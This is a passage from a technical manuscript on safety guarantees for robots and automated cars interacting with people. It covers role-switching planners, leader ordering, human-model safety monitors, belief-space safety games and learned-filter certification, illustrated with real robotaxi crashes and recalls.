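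Earlier controllers from the same line of work, for intersections and forced merges, estimated whether the driver was acting as leader or follower and responded to that role. He, Dong and Li let the car try to change it. They assume that the driver is also estimating the car's role and tends to take the opposite one. If the driver's current role matches the one they estimate for the car, they switch with probability $p_a$. The car plans 5 seconds ahead, considering both roles the driver could have now and both roles they could have after seeing its first moves. It favours plans with at least a 98% predicted chance of keeping the cars 7.5 metres apart.

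The simulations covered 1,000 encounters for each setting. Both cars started about 20 metres from the crossing point at about 4 metres per second, with some variation for the human driver. The table shows encounters in which the driver initially meant to go first.

| How the automated car plans | Driver's real $p_a$ | $p_a$ the car assumes | Automated car goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a fixed yielding role | 1 | – | 0% |
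| Tries to change the driver's role | 1 | 1 | 87.8% |
| Tries to change the driver's role | 0.3 | 1 | 78.1% |
| Tries to change the driver's role | 1 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Tries to change the driver's role | 1 | 0.95 | 0% |

The car took the lead from most drivers who had meant to keep it, even when it overestimated how easily they would give way. A driver who switches with probability 0.3 at each opportunity has an 83% chance of having switched after five. The sudden drop in the last row comes from the 98% limit, because a car that estimates a 5% chance of the driver not switching stops trying to get the driver to switch.

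None of the simulated encounters ended in a collision, but every simulated driver followed the role-switching model, and $p_a$ was never below 0.3. The results therefore don't show what happens when a driver has decided not to yield or isn't looking. He, Dong and Li plan to test the method with real people and compare it with other planners.

### Carrying an object together

A person and a robot arm carrying a large panel together can switch leaders many times in one job. The person may want to change the route, while the robot may have better information about where the panel has to end up or how close its joints are to their limits. The panel may also block the person's view.

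A common way to share control is to add the two commands with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$u = \alpha u_H + (1-\alpha) u_R.$$

If the person pushes right with 10 newtons and the robot pushes left with 4, the combined push is 7.2 newtons to the right when $\alpha = 0.8$. When $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 1.2 newtons to the left, so the robot is in effect leading.

*Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory* (Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi, 2023) applies a weight, $\alpha$, to what each side wants. The robot arm is made to behave like a mass on a spring with a damper, and both partners push it. When the human leads, the robot solves a cooperative game in which $\alpha$ sets how much each side's cost counts. The controller can also switch to a non-cooperative game, where each side minimises its own cost and $\alpha$ changes how much position counts in the robot's cost. Fuzzy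 rules adjust $\alpha$ during the task, allowing intermediate values between "human leads" and "robot leads".

The paper reports that, in three sets of experiments, this approach generally took less force from the person and was more accurate than two standard controllers. The model doesn't yet include contact between the object and its surroundings.

When a human and a robot are in physical contact, each can feel the other push and adjust at once. Neither has to commit before the other responds, so the leader is the partner whose aims count for more. Two cars can't coordinate this way because they touch only when they collide.

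### Choosing an order for many robots

With more than two agents, someone may have to decide the whole order of moves. Eight aircraft on crossing paths can take priority in 40,320 orders. In *Who Plays First?*, Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) search for the order that minimizes the agents' total cost. Their method is meant for settings where a regulator can impose the order, such as air traffic control.

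For any order, the first aircraft plans as if it were alone and sends its plan to the rest. The second avoids the first, the third avoids both, and so on. Hu and colleagues use branch and bound to avoid trying every order. Suppose three aircraft, A, B and C, are converging. The search puts A first and lets B and C avoid A while ignoring each other. If the total cost is 12, no full order that starts with A can have a lower one, because making B and C avoid each other can't reduce the cost. If the search has already found that the order B, C, A has a total cost of 10, it can discard both orders that start with A. The search also saves work when two aircraft don't conflict, because their relative order then makes no difference.

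The method provably finds the best order if a partial order's cost never overestimates the cost of completing it. This condition holds if the planner always finds the best trajectories, but the method uses a fast planner that finds only locally optimal ones. The planner might return a cost of 12 for a partial order that could be completed for 9, and the search could then discard the best order.

By a separate theorem, planning one after another gives a local Stackelberg equilibrium, even though the first aircraft ignores the others. In such an equilibrium, no aircraft gains from a small change of plan once it accounts for how the aircraft that plan after it would respond. The theorem assumes that the aircraft affect one another only through the risk of collision, and that each pair shares that risk equally. It also assumes a *cautious follower*, meaning that no small change to the follower's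 plan could reduce the collision cost further, even if the leader deviates slightly. The leader then gains nothing by making room for a follower. For example, moving 10 metres aside might save the follower a long detour, but it would only add to the leader's own cost.

Hu and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each number of aircraft. With six, the results were as follows.

| How the order is set | Time until the last aircraft arrives | Runs over 55 seconds |
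|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | 22.2 s | 2% |
| First come, first served | 31.8 s | 9% |
| Random | 33.6 s | 20% |
| No order (approximate Nash play) | 50.9 s | 96% |

In simulations with six drones forming a half circle around a seventh, Hu and colleagues' method took 67 seconds on average, compared with 89 for a random order. This comparison measures efficiency. The planners kept twice the distance that counted as a collision, and a separate safety program overrode them when necessary. Hu and colleagues also ran the method on four miniature trucks. At a roundabout, it made one truck yield to two that were about to enter. They note that this went against common traffic rules but helped the fleet as a whole.

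A human driver in that truck might well have refused. The robots accept whatever place in the order they receive, even when it changes every few seconds, and broadcast their plans to those behind them, whereas people choose their own role and don't publish their trajectories. The regulator would also need to know how much a delay matters to each person, and people who gain by exaggerating this may do so. The cautious-follower assumption is harder still to defend for people, because it relies entirely on whoever comes later in the order to avoid a collision, so if the human comes second and isn't looking, neither party acts to prevent one.

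A designer could put the human first and search only over the order of the robots. With one human and five robots, that leaves 120 orders instead of 720, and no robot depends on the human to give way. But the robots must know the human's path to plan around it, and if the human doesn't broadcast a plan, they have to rely on a forecast.

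## Testing the human model during the interaction

A robot that relies on a forecast of a person's behaviour can check it against what the person does. If a driver who was expected to brake is still holding speed, the robot can become more cautious before the mistake becomes dangerous. Tian and colleagues built a safety monitor for automated cars on this idea. The monitor computes the unsafe set as in worst-case analysis, but considers fewer human actions as long as the driver's behaviour fits a Stackelberg model. When the fit is poor, the monitor is meant to return to the full worst-case set.

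In the corridor example, the robot sidesteps at 0.5 metres per second and is four seconds from a person directly ahead. It is unsafe if the person might sidestep at 0.8 metres per second, but safe if it can rule out sidestepping speeds above 0.3 metres per second.

### Estimating the role and the fit

The monitor uses two models of the driver, because it doesn't know whether the driver will lead or follow. With $\mathbf{u}_R$ for the robot's plan and $\mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u}_H)$ for its best response to the driver's trajectory, they are

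$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid \text{follower}) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\, \mathbf{u}_H,\, \mathbf{u}_R)}, \qquad P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid \text{leader}) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\, \mathbf{u}_H,\, \mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u}_H))}.$$

$\beta$ is the robot's confidence in the model, as in Fisac and colleagues' planner, but here the robot estimates it during the interaction. When $\beta$ is near zero, every trajectory is about equally likely.

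At each time step, the monitor does the following.

1. It compares the driver's last two seconds with six hypotheses, made up of the two roles and three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20), and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule.
2. It averages the predictions of all six, weighted by those probabilities, over a finite list of trajectories that the driver might follow for the next two seconds.
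3. It discards every trajectory whose probability is no higher than a threshold $\varepsilon$ of 0.001.
4. It finds the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate in the remaining trajectories, and assumes that the driver may use anything in between at any moment.
5. It looks up the unsafe set for those limits in a collection computed beforehand. If the car reaches the edge of that set, the safety controller takes over from the planner.

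Suppose the robot is merging and knows that the driver is a follower. The driver would score 0 for braking, −0.5 for holding speed and −1 for accelerating. These invented scores give the following predictions.

| $\beta$ | Brakes | Holds speed | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 33% | 32% |

If the three values of $\beta$ are equally likely at first, the driver has to brake eight times in a row before the probability of acceleration drops below 0.001 and the monitor stops considering acceleration. If the driver then holds speed once, that probability jumps back to 0.19. A safety device should need more evidence to rule out an action than to consider it again.

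When confidence in the human model is low, the monitor returns to the full unsafe set only if the threshold $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a thesis with a chapter on the same monitor, notes that $\varepsilon$ should be less than one divided by the number of trajectories on the list. With 2,000 trajectories and no confidence in the model, each would have a probability of 0.0005. A threshold of 0.001 would then discard all of them when the monitor should keep them all. The smallest $\beta$ is also 0.1 rather than zero, so a trajectory with a very poor score can still fall below the threshold.

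The monitor discards human actions that are unlikely *given the robot's plan*, but the safety controller abandons that plan when it takes over, so the discarded actions may become likely. For example, the monitor may have discarded acceleration because a driver was braking to let the robot merge, but the driver may speed up again once the robot aborts the merge.

### Tests with three kinds of driver

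Tian and colleagues simulated a roundabout merge and a highway lane change, with 20 interactions for each kind of driver. "Modelled" drivers play the Stackelberg game well, "noisy" ones play it imperfectly, and "unmodelled" ones hold their controls constant, like someone who isn't paying attention. According to Bajcsy, the drivers who played the game were randomly assigned to lead or follow. The car's planner always assumed that they were followers, so the monitor had real errors to detect when they were leaders.

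| Scenario | Driver | Override rate, full unsafe set | Override rate, restricted set | Gain in the robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
| Roundabout | Unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway | Modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
| Highway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
| Highway | Unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

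The monitor intervened much less with drivers who fitted the model, and almost as often as before with those who didn't. No interaction ended in a collision under either method, but with 20 interactions per condition, the true collision rate could be as high as 14%.

The units of the override rate are unclear. Tian and colleagues define it as the average number of time steps during which the safety controller is active, but they describe the drop from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20% fewer activations. If these were counts, the drop would be 80%. The description fits only if the figures are percentages of time steps, which differ by 18.6 percentage points. The collision rate has the same problem. They define it as an average number of interactions, but it reaches 25 in another table, which makes sense only as a percentage. The thesis repeats both the definition and the 20%. With either unit, the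 monitor removed about four fifths of the overrides in that condition.

Two further tests each removed one part of the method. One removed the confidence estimate, so the monitor always assumed that drivers behaved as the game predicted and estimated only their role. With unmodelled drivers in the roundabout, its override rate fell to 11.3, but 25% of the interactions ended in a collision. The monitor's unsafe set was too small because it left out actions these drivers took.

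The other test kept the confidence estimate but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores the robot. There were no collisions with modelled drivers, but the override rate was 24.7, slightly higher than with the full unsafe set. The simpler model could not account for these drivers' reactions to the robot, so the estimated confidence in it stayed low. The full method therefore depends on the game for its efficiency and on the confidence estimate for its safety.

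Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the restricted unsafe set with the full one and with a set computed in hindsight from the range of the other driver's actions over the next two seconds. The restricted set was significantly smaller than the full set, and the recorded drivers entered it less often, though they still did sometimes. Even the hindsight set was more conservative than real driving.

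On average, the restricted set was larger than the hindsight set, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that it remains protective. But the set could still have been too small at some moments. A replay also can't show what would have happened after an override, because the recorded driver does not react to anything the robot does differently.

### Estimating whether a person is concerned

A pedestrian looking at a phone may walk just like one who has seen the car and expects it to stop. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, estimate a single yes-or-no quantity that covers both. Call it $c$, although they also use the letter $\beta$. The person chooses the action that minimises

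$$Q_{\text{goal}} + c\, Q_{\text{safety}},$$

where $Q_{\text{goal}}$ is a cost for being far from where they want to go and $Q_{\text{safety}}$ is a cost for being close to the robot. A *concerned* person has $c = 1$. An *unconcerned* person has $c = 0$, either because they don't know about the danger or because they leave safety to the robot. The distinction between these two reasons doesn't matter for predicting the next step, since both people keep walking.

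The robot updates its belief about $c$ after every action it observes, and that belief can change quickly. In the later version by Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, the robot gives a 52% probability to the action that the model predicts and 2% to each of the 24 others. If a concerned person would stop and an unconcerned one would walk on, seeing the person stop raises the probability that they are concerned from 50% to 96% in one step, even if they stopped to tie a shoelace. If the person does something that the model predicts in neither case, the robot gives it a 2% probability in both, and its belief about $c$ does not change.

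When the risk of collision limits what the robot in the 2021 paper can do, it can also give a warning, such as flashing a car's high beams, and observe the person's response. In a simulation, an unconcerned pedestrian kept walking and the car came to a full stop. A pedestrian who was willing to cooperate but hadn't noticed the car ran back to the pavement after the warning, and the car drove on without stopping. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency, though the gain is for the car rather than the pedestrian.

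The simulations also included concerned pedestrians who misjudged where the car was and so reacted late. If their error was large enough, they had already passed the middle of the road and ran forward instead of back. Until they reacted, the robot classified them as unconcerned. That mistake causes only an unnecessary stop, whereas classifying an unconcerned person as concerned could lead to a collision.

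Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tested the newer version on a real wheeled robot, a LoCoBot, which tracked a walking person with a laser scanner and made two decisions per second. The robot distinguished a concerned person from an unconcerned one and made a wider detour around the unconcerned person. The researchers report 62% more deviation from its shortest path, but their measure adds up the robot's squared distance from its goal at every time step, so waiting also increases it. The robot's speed was limited to 0.1 metres per second in each direction, so the experiment is a better test of whether the robot can recognise an unconcerned person than of whether it can avoid one at speed.

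Neither version guarantees safety. At each step it looks ahead, the robot keeps the predicted probability of a collision below a limit, which is 10% in the 2021 simulation and 5% in the later work. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a plan that meets the limit now may lead to a state where no plan can meet it.

### When the belief is out of date

Both methods learn about people from their past behavior, so the robot detects a change only after it has happened. A driver who braked eight times may accelerate the ninth time, and a pedestrian who was watching the car may look down at a phone.

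Suppose the robot in the corridor has ruled out sidesteps faster than 0.3 metres per second. It calculates that it can walk straight ahead until the person is three seconds away and still get past. If the person then starts to sidestep at 0.8 metres per second, the robot immediately corrects its belief and recomputes the unsafe set. But at three seconds, the new set includes every offset up to 1.5 metres, and the robot is at zero, so the correction comes too late to keep it out of the unsafe set.

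Tian and colleagues' monitor therefore has no worst-case proof. Its calculation for each moment is sound if the driver stays within the assumed limits, but the robot is not guaranteed to remain safe when those limits widen. Their tests also provide little evidence about this case. None of the three kinds of driver was designed to cooperate first and then stop, and the unmodelled drivers behaved oddly from the start and never changed, which gave the monitor time to lower its confidence in the human model.

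### Treating the belief as part of the state

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the robot's future beliefs in the safety calculation. It combines the physical state $x$ and the robot's belief $b$ into one state $z = (x, b)$. The physical state still follows the dynamics, and the belief follows the robot's learning rule, which its designers know. The analysis can then compute what the robot will believe after each possible human action, and whether it will learn enough about the human in time to stay safe.

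In their main example, a car doesn't know whether the person crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction only. The robot guards against a type's actions only while the belief in that type is at or above a threshold, such as 20%. Let $\hat{U}_H(z)$ be the set of actions that remain. If $g(x)$ is the safety margin and $F$ gives the next combined state, the part of their equation that concerns safety is

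$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max_{u_R} \min_{u_H \in \hat{U}_H(z)} V\big(F(z, u_R, u_H)\big) \Big\}.$$

This is the worst-case game from the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, except that the human's options depend on the robot's belief. The full version also requires the robot to reach its goal and allows for noise.

The worst-case human in this game can deceive the car about which type of person they are. In one simulation, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider, which kept the car's belief near 50%. The car then turned left. To stay in its way, the person had to move in a direction that only a pedestrian could, which revealed their type, and the car turned right and passed in front of them. The car tested the person because it calculated that the information would make it safer, not because anyone had programmed it to run a test.

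The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, which says that the person takes only actions available to some type to which the robot already assigns at least the threshold probability. If this always holds and the robot starts in a state where $V$ is not negative, the robot reaches its goal without a collision. Types may lose and regain probability along the way, because the calculation allows for this. With a threshold of zero, the robot guards against every type, which gives an ordinary worst-case guarantee over the types the designers listed.

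This answers part of the objection. A robot using this method would not walk straight at the person in the corridor if the person's next few steps could both revive its belief in a faster type and leave it no room. But the guarantee still depends on the person giving some warning before doing something dangerous. If the belief in "Segway rider" is 15% and the person suddenly moves at 8 metres per second, the theorem's assumption is false and its guarantee does not apply. The assumption is also an odd one to make about people, because whether a person satisfies it depends on what the robot believes about them, which they cannot see.

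Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version with five state variables, small enough to solve accurately on a grid. Of 1,000 simulations where the hypothesis held, none failed. They took 4.73 seconds on average to finish, compared with 6.27 seconds for a policy that guarded against both types throughout. When the simulated person could also take actions from types the robot considered only 5% likely, 3.3% of runs failed.

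The full example has 18 variables, including the robot's belief about nine places the person might be heading for. A grid is impossible at that size, so neural networks trained on simulated games between the car and a hostile person approximate the solution. A run fails if the car hits the person or leaves the road.

| How the car treats uncertainty | Failures, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis violated | Failed or ran out of time, hypothesis holds |
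|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely type | 40.7% | 62.5% | 40.7% |
| Drops unlikely types, guards against the rest | 31.2% | 51.3% | 39.5% |
| Guards against every type | 22.3% | 8.1% | 84.6% |
| Includes future beliefs (Deception Game) | 5.7% | 36.4% | 5.9% |

The new method was best by a wide margin when its assumption held, and it failed in only 0.5% of runs against a person who walked to a goal with some noise. When the assumption did not hold, it did over four times worse than the policy that guarded against everything. The first column also shows the effect of approximation. In theory, the last two policies never fail from a safe starting state, but Hu and colleagues state that the policies have no guarantee once a neural network replaces the exact solution.

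A wrong initial belief does not always lead to a collision. In one simulation, the car began 92% sure that the person would not cross, and gave every other destination a probability of 1%, which was below the threshold. The person crossed anyway and later reversed direction abruptly, violating the hypothesis. The car still avoided them, while the first two policies in the table led to collisions and the third left the car stuck until time ran out. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the 36.4% figure is a better guide to what usually happens against a hostile opponent.

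### Certifying the learned filter

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, supplies a statistical guarantee for the neural version, using it as a filter that overrides another controller when necessary. The approach belongs to the same family as the conformal prediction sets described earlier. Draw $N$ starting states at random from the region that the filter considers safe, simulate ten seconds from each, and count the $k$ runs that fail. Then find a failure rate $q$ high enough that so few failures would be very unlikely:

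$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} q^i (1-q)^{N-i} \le 10^{-5}.$$

The true failure rate is then below $q$, with at most a one in 100,000 chance that the sample was misleading. This bound doesn't require the inference hypothesis to hold or the neural network to be accurate, because the simulations include the errors from both.

In the pedestrian and Segway example, 438 of 20,000 runs failed, which certifies a safety rate of 97.34%. Most failures came from the robot's wrong beliefs about the person, since 338 of them occurred in the 475 runs where the person did something outside the robot's inferred set. Only 100 of the other 19,525 runs failed, or about 0.5%.

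Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether the robot's inference will stay reliable for the whole encounter. Demanding a larger safety margin everywhere would also raise the certified rate, but it would exclude many states where the robot's beliefs are reliable. The classifier rejects 4.67% of starts. Among 20,000 new runs from the starts it accepts, 107 failed, which gives a certified rate of 99.21%. The robot's inference had still gone wrong in 101 of the 107 failed runs.

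The classifier's mistakes do not invalidate the certificate, because the failures they cause are included in the count. However, the certificate applies to an average over encounters, and all the simulated encounters were with the same hostile opponent. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures. This is plausible but not proved, and a distracted person could behave in a way that a clever opponent never would.

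Like the conformal sets, the certificate assumes that the robot's actions do not change the distribution of encounters. Hu notes that the guarantee may no longer hold if they change it substantially.

When the classifier rejects a starting state, Hu proposes handing control back to a human driver or switching to a more conservative filter that is certified safe in that state. The robot makes this check at the beginning of an encounter, when there is usually still room to stop. It can repeat the check later, but by then the conservative filter may have no safe action left.

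## How accidents happen when an assumption fails

The shield's safety proof assumes that drivers always avoid accidents, but real accidents contradict this. Inala and colleagues attribute such accidents to drivers missing a safe action or not anticipating what others do. They expect the first when a driver doesn't see the other car, and the second when someone drives aggressively.

Strictly, only the missed action contradicts the assumption. The driver in their model prepares for a limited set of robot actions, so a driver who crashes because the robot did something outside that set may still fit every assumption about what drivers want. In the 2021 paper, Inala and colleagues no longer call this a contradiction and instead list the same two causes as ways that accidents can still happen.

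If the shield works, an unexpected robot action shouldn't cause a crash by itself, because the backup actions would still bring the robot and the human safely to a stop. Something else would also have to go wrong, such as a driver braking too late.

### A driver who brakes one second late

Suppose a robot car is 8.3 metres ahead of a human driver, both travelling at 10 metres per second. The robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the driver at 2. If they start braking together, the driver stops just behind the robot. If the driver holds speed for one second first, the gap in metres after $t$ seconds is

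$$8.33 - \tfrac{3}{2}t^2 + (t-1)^2 = 9.33 - 2t - \tfrac12 t^2$$

from the moment the driver brakes until the robot stops. It reaches zero after about 2.8 seconds. The robot is then moving at 1.7 metres per second and the driver at 6.5, so they collide at a closing speed of about 4.8 metres per second.

To avoid this, the gap must be at least 18.3 metres, because the driver travels 10 metres during the delay and 25 while braking, and the robot stops in 16.7. The table gives the same calculation for other delays.

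| Driver's delay | Gap needed | Closing speed at impact, starting 8.3 m apart | Braking that would still avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.3 m | no collision | 2.0 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 9.3 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.1 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 13.3 m | 4.3 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 18.3 m | 4.8 m/s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 23.3 m | 5.5 m/s | 5.0 m/s² |

The shield allows the robot to be 8.3 metres ahead because that distance is just enough to avoid a collision, so even a delay of a tenth of a second causes one. The last column shows that the late driver could still avoid the collision by braking harder. Many drivers would do so once they saw how close the robot was, but the proof can't assume this.

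A one-second delay before braking is ordinary, and accident investigators use reaction times of about that length. The formal model, however, requires a driver with no safe plan left to take an action from the backup set at the next step. If that set contains only braking at 2 metres per second squared or more, a driver who holds speed for a second violates the assumption for ten steps in a row, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Some of the unsafe runs with real participants may have happened this way.

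Adding "hold speed" to the backup set would not help, because holding speed is coasting, which the set can't include. The designer could instead let the set change with time, which Inala and colleagues describe as an easy extension, so that the driver could hold speed for up to one second and would then have to brake. The response time $\rho$ has the same role in responsibility-sensitive safety, which gives the same 18.3 metres here if the driver doesn't accelerate during the delay. With this change, the robot would need more than twice as much room to merge.

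### Robots that do something unexpected

Now suppose the driver reacts at once and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but the robot brakes at 8 instead of the expected 3. The driver hits it at about 6.5 metres per second. The driver could have avoided the collision by braking at 3.4. If the robot brakes at 8 and the driver also reacts one second late, the driver would have to brake at 10.9 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, more than ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road.

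Something like this happened twice in April 2024 to test vehicles run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox described both crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. In Las Vegas, a Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake, and the motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Both vehicles had a safety driver on board.

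Each crash partly fits both of the manuscript's explanations. The Las Vegas crash resembles the case of the overtaking driver in the shield's proof, who is safe only if the robot brakes no harder than expected. In San Francisco, the vehicle caused a collision by trying to avoid one that wasn't going to happen. But both riders were close behind a vehicle or approaching it fast, and may have left too little room even for ordinary braking.

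NHTSA looked beyond these two crashes and analysed Zoox's records of hard braking by the automated system, which it had requested from the company. It concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025, although it had finished installing a new version in November 2024. It reported no cases of either problem after April 2024.

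A robot can also surprise people by failing to stop. Children getting off an American school bus may cross the road in front of it, relying on other traffic to stop for its flashing red lights. In the model's notation, the set of robot actions they expect, $\hat{U}_R$, contains little besides remaining stopped. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the school district in Austin documented 19 violations by Waymo's robotaxis. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

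Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct this. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said it was fully in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The lack of collisions is only partly reassuring, because a child who isn't in the car's path at that moment avoids one by luck.

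Zoox had a milder problem of the same kind. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), the company reported that its vehicles sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. A driver in the next lane who expects a Zoox vehicle to stay in its lane has no reason to leave room for it to cross the line.

### Wrong predictions about who will yield

The manuscript's two explanations take the human's point of view. In some crashes, the more obvious mistake is the robot's prediction of the human.

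On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car was trying to get round sandbags at the side of a street in Mountain View, California. According to the company's accident report, quoted by Live Science, the car waited for a few vehicles to pass and then started to move back towards the centre of the lane. A public bus was approaching on its left. The car had predicted that the bus would yield, according to *DMV*, an Associated Press story carried by CBS News. The car's left front struck the right side of the bus at 2 miles per hour, while the bus was travelling at 15. Nobody was injured.

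This is the main risk for a robot that leads. The shield would have calculated how much room the bus needed to stop. At 15 miles per hour, a bus that brakes at 2 metres per second squared takes about 11 metres to stop, so the car could safely have pulled out only if the bus was at least that far back. Since the car hit the side of the bus, the bus must have been much closer.

Google adjusted its software so that its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield, as reported in Business Insider India's *Google's self-driving cars learned an important lesson about driving near buses* (2016). The change makes the forecast more accurate for large vehicles, but a planner that relies on its forecast can still wrongly expect a delivery van or a driver looking at a phone to yield.

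On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, a Zoox robotaxi made the opposite mistake. A passenger car was edging towards the road at a right angle to the robotaxi's path. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered right. The passenger car stopped to let it pass, and the two collided. The robotaxi was empty and nobody was hurt.

The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". Tian and colleagues found the same weakness in simulation, where a monitor that always relied on its model of the driver had collisions with drivers who didn't fit the model. In Las Vegas, the other driver braked to a stop, which most people would call safe. The human backup set contains that action, so a shield of the kind Inala and colleagues propose would have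 had to check the robotaxi's manoeuvre against a car that stopped.

The Google car assumed that the other driver would yield, and the Zoox car assumed that the other driver would not. Neither assumption is always the cautious one, because pulling out is dangerous if the other vehicle keeps moving, and steering behind a moving car is dangerous if it stops. A safe plan has to work whether or not the other driver yields, or the robot has to keep enough room to change the plan when it learns what the driver is doing.

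A car needs more room to recover from a wrong prediction when it is moving faster. Zoox found that the prediction fault in its software could cause a crash only above 40 miles per hour. At that speed, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop, compared with about 8 metres at 25 miles per hour. Before the corrected software was ready, the company resumed driverless service in areas where its vehicles drove more slowly. The software could still make wrong predictions there, but the vehicles had time to recover. Zoox updated the whole fleet by 17 April and recalled the old software on 270 vehicles.

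### Failures that the human model leaves out

The proof also assumes that the robot knows where everyone is, that its model of the vehicles is right, that it starts in a safe state, and that only one human matters. If any of these assumptions fails, an accident can happen even if the human does everything the theorem requires.

A small measuring error can cause a collision when the shield leaves no slack. If the sensors measure the gap as 8.4 metres when it is actually 7.4, the shield accepts the gap. A driver who immediately brakes at 2 metres per second squared then hits the robot at about 1.9 metres per second.

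The robot may also fail to notice a hazard. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke (NHTSA, 2026, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*). Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis the month before, after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). No assumption about other drivers could have prevented these incidents, because the danger came from the location rather than from another driver.

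Errors in the dynamics model make the shield's distances wrong. On ice where no car can brake harder than 1.5 metres per second squared, a robot travelling at 10 metres per second needs 33.3 metres to stop, not the 16.7 its shield assumes. If a stationary car is 25 metres ahead, the shield will wrongly treat the situation as safe, and the robot will hit the car at 5 metres per second.

The theorem starts with both vehicles at rest. On a real street, new people keep appearing, and each one in effect creates a new starting state for the robot. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. This happened during school drop-off, less than two blocks from the school. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026)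 gives the car's speed at impact as less than 6 miles per hour, or 2.7 metres per second.

Such a crash can happen even when the car reacts and brakes quickly. In an invented example, a car travelling at 7 metres per second reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs about 4.5 metres to stop. If a child appears 4 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 2.7 metres per second. It could only have avoided the collision by slowing down before the child appeared. In Santa Monica there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, which are good reasons to slow down before anyone steps out. A model that includes only one visible human can't represent this decision, because the person who might step out isn't in its state yet.

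An action that is safe for one person may endanger another. In the 2024 crash in Las Vegas, a motorcyclist ran into the Zoox vehicle after it braked for a cyclist. A third party can also leave a person unable to act. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. The preprint identifies this crash and one in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, as the two that led to the closure of automated driving programmes.

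In the shield's proof, a situation counts as safe once both sides are at rest, but the robot will eventually move again. Zoox recalled software in May 2025 because a stopped vehicle might start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). The company called the circumstances rare. A person in that position can't brake or step aside, so the only protection is for the robot to remember that they are there.

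### How often other vehicles hit automated cars from behind

If robot vehicles often brake when people don't expect it, other vehicles should rear-end them more often than human-driven ones. Two comparisons of rear-end collision rates had opposite results.

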